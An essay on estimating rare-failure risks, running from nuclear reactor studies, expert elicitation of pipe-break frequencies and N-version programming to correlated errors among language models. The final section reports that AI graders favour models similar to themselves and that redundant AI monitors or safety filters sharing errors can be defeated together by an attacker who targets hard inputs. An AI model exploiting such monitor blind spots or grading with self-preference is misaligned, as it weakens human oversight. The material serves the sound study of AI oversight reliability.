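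The second calculation is less independent of the first than it looks. Raju assumes that safety improved by at most a factor of 50 over the whole record. Under that assumption, Areva's figure for today implies a historical average of no more than about 9 in a million, or 0.14 expected accidents in total. The assumption therefore nearly rules out Areva's claim before the data are considered. The historical record still makes Areva's figure hard to believe, because the new design would have to be about 700 times safer than the historical average. But no reactor of that design had started operating when Raju wrote, so there was no operating record to test the claim against.

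Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between recorded and calculated frequencies should make analysts re-examine their methods. They also say that published uncertainty ranges, which typically span a factor of ten or more, usually cover only parameter uncertainty.

### What went wrong at Fukushima

The backup diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi were working after the earthquake of March 2011, but the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the 13. Raju points out that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. Siu and colleagues cite estimates that core damage began after about 4 hours in one reactor, 42 in another and 77 in the third.

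An analyst could have underestimated the probability of this accident in several ways. The fault tree might have included a flood that disables all the generators but given it too low a frequency, which better evidence about past tsunamis would correct. Or the tree might have included generators that fail to start or run out of fuel, but no flood. Better data on generators wouldn't fix that omission. If the data showed that the generators were more reliable than expected, the estimate would fall further while the flood risk stayed the same.

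The error at Fukushima was closer to setting the wrong limit on a scenario that had been considered. The plant's owner had assessed the plant against tsunami waves of up to about 6 metres, but the 2011 tsunami reached about 14 metres. Stopping the analysis at 6 metres in effect sets the frequency of all higher waves to zero.

The remedy is to estimate how often waves of each height arrive and what damage they would do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that waves of 6 to 10 metres arrive once in 500 years and knock out all power one time in five, and that higher waves arrive once in 1,000 years and always knock it out. Tsunamis would then cause a total loss of power with a frequency of 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014 per year, or about once in 700 years. If core damage follows, the frequency from this scenario alone is 28 times the whole WASH-1400 estimate.

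Rasmussen's team also left earthquakes out of its calculation as insignificant. The team put the frequency of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design limit at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, and the chance that an earthquake at the limit would cause a core melt at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Multiplying the two high figures gives 1 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the team's total. The AEC staff questioned both inputs, which was a reason to do the calculation. They thought damaging ground motion might be about five times more likely than the team had assumed, which would make the high result as large as the total. They also thought that for well-designed plants, the chance would be at or below the low end of the team's range for a core melt.

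A single accident can also mislead people. Siu and colleagues ask what people would have learned if the same earthquake had sent a much smaller tsunami to Fukushima Daiichi. The plant might have survived, and people might have mistaken its survival for evidence that the analysis was sound.

### Allowing for an unsound argument

Nobody can list every limit that analysts have set in the wrong place, but it is possible to allow for the chance that they have made some such mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) proposed a way to do this in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about very unlikely catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

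P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A risk report usually gives only P(X|A), the probability if its own argument is right. Suppose this is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is 11 in a million, and about nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

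An obvious objection is that the two added numbers are guesses. They are, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Probability of catastrophe if it is | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | About 1,000 in a million |

The figure of 11 in a million rests on guesses, but reporting one in a million without the extra term also rests on a guess, that the term is negligible. If the catastrophe would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the argument is unsound, the term is negligible only if the chance of unsoundness is well below 1 in 1,000. Few arguments about complex systems deserve that much trust, and the Lewis review is a reason not to give it to a reactor study by default.

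Another objection is that an unsound argument can also overstate a probability, as the industry's consultants thought WASH-1400 had. This matters less than understating it, because if the stated probability is one in a million, the true probability can be lower by at most one in a million but higher by far more.

For reactors, the accident record can replace the guess about how often accidents would happen if the analysis were unsound. Areva's figure is about 0.7 in a million a year. Suppose that if the analysis behind it is unsound, the design is only as safe as the historical average of one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years (counting Fukushima once). A 1% chance of unsoundness then raises the estimate to 4.6 in a million, and a 10% chance raises it to about 40. The historical average may be too pessimistic for a modern design. At a tenth of that rate, the 1% case gives only 1.1 in a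 million. The formula gives a range in this example, but using it requires people to state how much they trust the analysis, which the original figure left out.

### A study as one expert's opinion

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, treated the WASH-1400 result as one expert's opinion. An analyst who takes this approach chooses a prior distribution around the study's estimate, wide enough to reflect how far such experts can be wrong, and doesn't have to accept the study's own error bars. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior on operating experience.

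A simple version expresses trust in the study as an imaginary accident record. Suppose an analyst gives the WASH-1400 figure the same weight as one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The actual American record adds one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so the new estimate is 2/23,840, or 84 in a million a year. (The prior here is a gamma distribution, which makes the update a matter of adding counts.) The result depends on the initial weight:

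| Weight given to the study | Before any experience | After the American record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 accidents in 200,000 reactor-years | 50 in a million | 54 in a million |
| 1 accident in 20,000 | 50 in a million | 84 in a million |
| 0.1 accidents in 2,000 | 50 in a million | 188 in a million |

An analyst who agreed with Lewis would choose one of the lower rows. This approach allows the study to be wrong by any amount, instead of treating it as simply sound or unsound. The analyst must still judge the weight, and formal methods for questioning a panel of experts can supply better evidence for that than one analyst's opinion of one study. The approach also can't identify which scenario the study omitted.

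The chance that an argument is unsound can be updated in the same way. In the Areva example, the analysis starts with a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case the historical average applies. If the first 100 reactor-years of operation included one core-damage accident, the chance that the analysis was unsound would rise from 1% to about 84%. If those years included no accident, the chance would barely change. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would take about 5,900 reactor-years without an accident.

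## Pipe breaks: frequencies from an expert panel

If a large cooling pipe breaks, a reactor can lose water faster than its normal supply can replace it, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. American rules require a plant's emergency cooling to cope with a complete break of its largest pipe. In the early 2000s, the NRC wanted to know whether it could base this requirement on a smaller break. It needed a frequency for each size of break, but no reactor's main cooling pipes had ever broken badly enough to cause such an accident.

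The available substitutes were poor. According to a later NRC account, the WASH-1400 team had taken its pipe-break frequencies mainly from oil and gas pipelines. Engineers can also calculate how cracks grow, but small changes in the inputs can greatly alter the results. The NRC therefore turned to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) describe the procedure in the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*.

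### Selecting and training the panel

The NRC first tried the procedure on its own staff, who filled in a questionnaire without an interviewer. They didn't always understand the questions, which made their answers worse, so the NRC added interviews to the formal version. It then listed 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12, all with at least 25 years of experience. The panel included European regulators, NRC consultants, and people who had worked for reactor manufacturers and plant owners.

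The panel first met in February 2003. Staff warned the members about common biases, such as staying too close to a starting figure, and gave them a practice exercise about the health of older American men. For each question, the members and some of the staff gave a middle value and a range that was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained the answer 82% of the time for the number of men 65 or over, but only 61% of the time for the rates of illnesses such as arthritis and diabetes.

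Other questions asked for ratios, such as how much more common an illness was in one age group than in another. For these, 71–72% of the ranges contained the answer. The NRC took this as support for asking the panel about ratios of break frequencies instead of the frequencies themselves. This evidence is weak, because the same few people answered both kinds of question and the questions were about illness.

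### From base cases to ratios

The panel divided the problem by pipe system, material, type of damage, load and maintenance. It defined five base cases for pipes, such as corrosion cracking in the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor. Four members estimated how often each would lead to a break, two using models of crack growth and two using operating records.

William Galyean, one of the latter, started from 2,647 reactor-years with no qualifying break. He counted this as half a break, a standard way to express having no prior opinion about the frequency, and got about 1.9 breaks per 10,000 reactor-years. He divided this total among pipes and other parts in proportion to their recorded cracks and leaks. He then reduced the frequency by a factor of about three for each step up in size through the panel's six categories.

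The other members could then answer by comparison. In an NRC example, a panellist judges that the pipes that cool a shut-down reactor are 100 times more likely than the base case to have a small break, but only 5 times more likely to have a very large one. He reasons that most of the recorded damage in those pipes came from vibration and similar stresses, which tend to cause small leaks. Multiplying these ratios by the base-case frequencies gives the frequencies for that system, and adding the frequencies for all the systems gives a total for the plant.

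This addition also had to allow for shared causes. One kind of corrosion can attack many pipes, so a panellist who underestimates it for one system will probably underestimate it for others. The NRC assumed the strongest possible correlation. This widens the range of the sum but leaves its mean unchanged, unlike the mean of the two-pump product discussed earlier.

### Interviews and revision

Each panellist had one to four months to prepare answers and then spent a day with an interviewing team that included engineers and a specialist in elicitation. The team looked for contradictions between each panellist's numbers and reasons. Panellists then had another one to four months to fix the problems.

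At a later meeting, the staff presented preliminary results and the reasoning behind unusual answers. Members could revise their answers afterwards, but most didn't. The NRC didn't push them to agree, so the remaining disagreement is some evidence of how uncertain the subject is.

### What the panel estimated

These are the group's figures for pressurised water reactors, the more common American type, after about 25 years of operation:

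| Size of opening (at least) | Median, per million reactor-years | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 cm | 3,900 | 7,300 | 690 to 23,000 |
| 4 cm | 140 | 640 | 7.6 to 2,400 |
| 8 cm | 3.4 | 16 | 0.21 to 61 |
| 18 cm | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.014 to 6.1 |
| 36 cm | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.00041 to 0.58 |
| 79 cm | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.000035 to 0.081 |

The mean frequency is about one break in 140 reactor-years for the smallest breaks and about one in 34 million for the largest. The uncertainty is greater for larger breaks, with the 95th percentile 33 times the 5th for the smallest and about 2,300 times the 5th for the largest.

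Only the first row has a record to check it against. The rate estimated from operating experience up to the end of 2006 was about 3,600 small breaks per million reactor-years, half the panel's mean. Most of these breaks were ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators. For all other parts, the panel's figure was about five times the recorded rate, which the NRC attributes to the panel's concern about a newer form of corrosion. For boiling water reactors, the other American type, the panel's figure was within 20% of the record. But the panellists had seen much of this record before they answered, so this is a weak test of their judgement. For the 18 cm row, by the rule of three, getting an upper bound as low as the panel's mean would take 1.9 million reactor-years without a break, or 19,000 years with a hundred reactors.

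The panel's figures also exclude breaks caused by earthquakes, dropped cranes, counterfeit materials or deliberate rule-breaking. Suppose an earthquake beyond the plant's design limit happens once in 10,000 years, the high end of the WASH-1400 team's range, and one such earthquake in 1,000 breaks the largest pipe. That would add 0.1 breaks per million years, more than three times the panel's mean for all the causes it considered. The NRC commissioned a separate study of earthquakes for this reason.

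### Correcting for overconfidence

The practice exercise had suggested that the panel's ranges would be too narrow, so for each frequency the analysts calculated the geometric mean of the panellists' error factors and raised any smaller error factor to that level. They did not change the medians. With error factors of 4, 10 and 25, for example, the geometric mean is 10, so only the first panellist's range changes. The mean of that panellist's distribution rises by a factor of about 1.9.

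The NRC also tried the harsher correction described earlier, which assumes that every 90% range has only a 50% chance of containing the true value. It raises an error factor of 3 to 15 and an error factor of 100 to about 75,000, so it widens the ranges most for the experts who had already admitted the most uncertainty. The NRC rejected the results as unsupportable.

The milder correction compares panellists only with one another, so it has no effect if all their ranges are equally too narrow. If the panellists were as overconfident about pipes as they were about ratios in the exercise, where their ranges contained the true value about 71% of the time, an error factor of 10 should have been about 36, and the mean would be four times as high.

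Very wide ranges also caused trouble. Some panellists gave an upper bound 1,000 times their middle value. A lognormal distribution with that spread has a mean 6,747 times its median, and the mean depends mostly on values far above any the panellist gave. The analysts moved everything above the 99.9th percentile down to that percentile, which reduces the ratio of mean to median to about 1,300. They had no data to support this cut-off over another.

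### Turning twelve opinions into one

The panellists mostly agreed about which kinds of damage mattered, but their frequency estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude. The 95% confidence intervals around the group's estimates span up to a factor of 1,000. If ten people contributed to an estimate with an interval that wide, one standard deviation among their answers is a factor of more than 100.

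With that much disagreement, the method of averaging matters a great deal. Suppose three experts give annual frequencies of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴:

- The geometric mean is (10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴)^(1/3) = 10⁻⁶.
- The arithmetic mean is (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴)/3 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 34 times higher.

The NRC used the geometric mean for its main results. When it tried the arithmetic mean instead, the group's means and 95th percentiles rose significantly, and no other choice in the analysis affected the results as much. It therefore declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose. For the emergency cooling rule, its staff looked at the results from all the methods.

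Which average is better depends on why the experts disagree. If each answer is the true frequency multiplied by a random error that is as likely to raise it as to lower it, the geometric mean is the natural estimate. The NRC assumed errors of this kind. But if one of the three experts has the right model of how pipes break, and nobody knows which one, the expected frequency of breaks is the arithmetic mean of their answers.

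The NRC objected that one or two high answers dominate the arithmetic mean. This is true, but a very low answer can distort the geometric mean in the same way. If the most optimistic expert above changed their answer from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹², the geometric mean would fall by a factor of 22 and the arithmetic mean would barely change. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. For tail risks, underestimating because of one optimist seems more dangerous than overestimating because of one pessimist, particularly if the pessimist knows of a failure mode that the others have missed.

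The assumption that errors balance out is also doubtful. The NRC argued that experts facing questions far beyond their experience are like ordinary people guessing facts from an almanac, and that a group's central guess is often close to the truth. But the panellists had all studied the same records and base cases, so a gap in those records could push all twelve answers in the same direction, and no average of them would correct it.

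The NRC also averaged the experts' estimates of each percentile separately, which hides disagreement. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ and another's is 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The geometric means of the end points give 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range of nearly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². The NRC used this second method as an alternative, and reported the disagreement separately in its main results.

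### Weighting experts by their record

All of these averages weight every panellist equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method called the classical model that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

Experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question. If they are well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. With N questions, the analyst calculates

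2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the calibration score. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, which applies the method to an invasive fish, accordingly defines the score as a p-value.

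For example, suppose the true answers to 10 questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in Anna's four intervals, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 in Ben's. Anna's calibration score is 0.83, and Ben's is 0.0018 because his ranges are too narrow. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so even if Ben's information score were twice Anna's, her weight would be about 230 times his. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

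Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative combinations than weighting them equally. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies, but this test favoured them because analysts scored them on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

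A fairer test is to set the experts' weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined judgments on the rest. Several researchers have tried this since Cooke's group published its database in 2008 (Cooke 2013, *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*). Lin and Cheng (2009) held out one question at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. In their test, performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations both beat the best single expert, but performance weighting no longer had a clear advantage.

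Holding out one question at a time is somewhat unfair to performance weights, though. If Ben did terribly on question 7, his score is higher when that question is left out, so he gets extra weight on the question he got wrong. Performance weights did better in tests that held out a fifth of the questions at a time, winning in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would happen by luck about once in 1,500 times.

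However, they did better because their distributions were about twice as informative, while their calibration on the held-out questions was about a quarter worse than that of equal weights. That tradeoff may be good for forecasting next year's fish stocks, but it is poor for estimating the risk of a rare disaster, where most of the expected harm can come from the upper end of the distribution.

The method does better at single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used the equally weighted average of the experts' medians as their baseline. Averaging whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved predictions by 29%, and doing the same with performance weights improved them by 58%. Applying performance weights only to the medians improved predictions by 43%. Cooke has an obvious stake in these results, but they suggest that some experts are better than others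 and that combining whole distributions improves predictions.

### Seed questions and very rare events

None of this shows that performance weights would have improved the panel's figures for the largest pipes. Seed questions need measured answers, so they mostly concern fairly frequent events. A panellist might know the rate of small leaks very well and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about how often a leak becomes a complete break.

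Asking directly about rare events doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one expert says a failure happens once in 10,000 trials and another says once in a million. After 100 trials without a failure, both look about equally good. It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure before the evidence favours the second expert by 20 to 1, and an analyst with that much data would have little need for experts.

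Seed questions can still identify an expert whose ranges are always too narrow. The better ones are about quantities close to the one of interest, such as how many cracks a future inspection will find. These test part of the expert's reasoning, but not the step from cracks to a complete break.

### The Delphi method

Another way to handle disagreement is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator then sends them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and they can revise their own. The process usually ends when the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others.

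The NRC's panellists also saw results and reasons before giving their final answers, but they had met in person and each had spent a day defending their reasoning to an interviewer. A Delphi expert may have to defend a number only in a short written comment, if at all.

Revision is useful when experts learn from one another, but they may also move towards the middle to avoid standing out. Suppose the experts who said 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ each move halfway to the median on a logarithmic scale, so the answers become 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The geometric mean is still 10⁻⁶, but the arithmetic mean falls by a factor of nine, even though nobody has learned anything new about pipes. An analyst should therefore keep the first-round answers and ask for the reason behind each change.

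### What the panel had to work with

The panel's estimates for the largest pipe breaks are weak, but its members had more information than most people who estimate risks from AI. They knew the physics of how metal cracks and could check parts of their models. One panellist, David Harris, varied the stress in his model of a boiling water reactor's pipe until the predicted leaks matched the recorded ones. With that stress, the model also predicted about the right number of cracks that had not yet gone through the pipe wall.

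Cracks and leaks are much more common than breaks. The NRC gave the panel a database of pipe damage and another of 216 cracks, leaks and similar events in other parts. Many panellists thought such events were a good guide to where a break was likely. Panels that estimate AI risks, such as the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks or the chance of an AI catastrophe, may have near misses to study, but they have no comparable theory of how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

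The pipes also changed slowly. The panel assumed that plants would keep operating much as before, and the NRC warned that large increases in reactor power could make the old records a poor guide. Even so, new forms of corrosion had surprised the industry more than once. The panel expected the largest breaks in pressurised water reactors to become about ten times more frequent over the next 35 years, largely because it worried about damage nobody had yet seen.

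The elicitation took five years from first meeting to final report, and its results still applied to the same plants. If an AI panel took that long, most users would have stopped using the models it described years before the report came out.

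## Separately built programs and language models that make the same errors

Experts who study the same records can share a mistake, and so can programmers who work from the same specification. Running extra copies of a program doesn't protect against a design fault, because every copy contains the fault and fails on the same input. Some engineers therefore use N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is accepted. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million.

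### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

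The programs rarely failed. Six never did, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level indicates, because the count was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence.

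Their counts also show how well smaller systems would have worked, averaged over every possible choice of programs:

| System | Failures per million inputs if independent | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One program | 700 | 700 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

A vote among three programs reduced failures about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. When one program failed on an input, a second failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, which is close to the 1.2% that the alpha factor gave for a pair of pumps.

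About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends.

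### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

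Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input and identical faults may rarely do so. The cosine mistake, for example, made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Their programs also failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. As for diversity, the specification in the critics' six-program experiment was 64 pages long and told programmers which algorithms to use.

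The best evidence against the critics is a later NASA experiment, which one of them helped to run. It used 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also found that the programs didn't fail independently.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. If three programs give three different wrong answers, the system can detect the disagreement and may be able to stop safely. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure because the system no longer does its job. Which view is right depends on the application. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway software that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree, but a flight-control computer can't stop the aircraft.

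The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs.

### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their programmers never influence one another. Let t(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For that particular input, two separately written versions both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets gives

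P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

The last step is the definition of variance. E[t] is the average version's failure rate, so E[t]² is the joint failure rate an analyst would calculate by assuming independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than that calculation implies.

Suppose half of all versions of a program fail on each of 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails on an average of 0.5% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. In fact both fail on an average of 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher. If one version has failed, the input must be among the 1%, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

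In Knight and Leveson's experiment, t had a mean of about 0.0007. The recorded joint failures imply that its standard deviation was about 0.0035, five times the mean.

The algebra is the same as for two pumps that share one uncertain failure rate. But better records would reduce the uncertainty about the pumps' failure rate, whereas some inputs will stay harder than others no matter how much data the analyst collects.

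Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In the example above, ten versions would all fail together on about 10 inputs in a million, compared with about 1 in 10²³ under independence. Voting can even increase the failure rate on some inputs. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails on it 65% of the time, and votes with more versions fail more often.

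Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[t_A] E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

A covariance can be negative, so versions built by different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose methods A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs, as in the example above. If these are entirely different inputs, the two versions never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both, they fail together on 0.125% of inputs, which is 50 times the rate for independent versions. The overlap would have to be only 1% for the two rates to match.

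Using different methods therefore helps to the extent that different inputs are hard for each method, which is difficult to know in advance. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

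Keeping teams apart can also cause errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing thought it would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answers

People are experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made code cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also use language models to check one another's work. These checks give less protection if the models make the same mistakes.

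*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged over pairs, on the first leaderboard, where random choices among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

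On the second leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would often choose the same ones. Errors in the answer key may also contribute, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Neither explanation fully accounts for the effects of company and architecture, since Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same questions.

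Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models give the same answer. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. For two models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.813. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

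Goel and colleagues found that κ tends to be higher for more capable models. They also asked nine models to grade other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A monitor that tends to make the same errors as the model it checks may therefore miss that model's mistakes.

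The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose two pairs of models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and every model gets 100 wrong:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions both get wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 6 | 24 |
| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 60% |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.27 |
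| Chance that both are wrong if at least one is | 5% | 25% |

The models in Pair 1 fail together exactly as often as independent models would, and those in Pair 2 do so four times as often, yet the measure used by Kim and colleagues is the same for both pairs. CAPA gives the pairs different values, but it combines how often models fail together with whether they choose the same wrong answer. Which wrong answer they choose doesn't matter if the models are safety filters, because two filters that miss the same attack have both failed, whatever they mistook it for.

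The last row comes closest to an alpha factor, though it includes coincidences that an alpha factor would leave out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) multiplies this chance by the rate of agreement on the wrong answer, which would give 3% for Pair 1 and 15% for Pair 2.

### When every model fails

A developer who combines more than two models also needs to know how often all of them fail at once. Correlations between pairs don't determine this. In the following example, three models answer four questions, each model fails twice, and each pair fails together once:

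| | Questions failed in case 1 | Questions failed in case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Model B | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Model C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

All three models fail on question 1 in the first case, but they never all fail together in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and measured the rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems. He compared this with a standard statistical model, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also uses for language models' errors. In its simplest form, it gives each language model a score on each question by combining a shared part and an individual part, both of which follow bell curves. The language model fails if its score is too low. Fitted to the pairwise correlations,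 this form predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% of problems. A more detailed version predicted 2.3%.

Chen's result is based on only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. If nine of the 17 had faulty answer keys or grading errors, the excess would disappear. Still, we would expect an excess under Eckhardt and Lee's theory if a few problems are far harder than the rest.

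How the answers are combined also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A safety filter that blocks a command when any one classifier flags it, rather than when a majority do, can benefit from a single correct classifier but raises more false alarms.

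Correlated errors also limit how precise a large panel's average can be. If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between single answers from different models on numerical estimation questions. At that level, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

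Unlike Kim and colleagues, the estimation study also found no clear sign that models from the same family make more similar errors. It covered only 15 small models and a different kind of task, so it is weak evidence against their much larger study. But it is a reason not to assume that buying models from different companies is enough to avoid shared errors.

### From exam errors to rare harm

None of these correlations can yet go into a fault tree as a common-cause parameter for catastrophic failures. Models often get exam questions wrong, and the correlation among those errors mostly reflects questions of ordinary difficulty. A rare joint failure depends on the few inputs with the highest t(x), which may not appear in the exam. The standard statistical model's estimate was already too low by a factor of about two for failures on 5% of problems, and nobody knows how far off it would be for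 failures that happen once in a million queries. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for ultra-reliable software in general.

Exam questions also aren't chosen to exploit weaknesses, as an attacker's inputs would be. In the earlier example, two versions failed together on 0.25% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who learned to find the hard 1% of inputs would defeat both versions 25% of the time.

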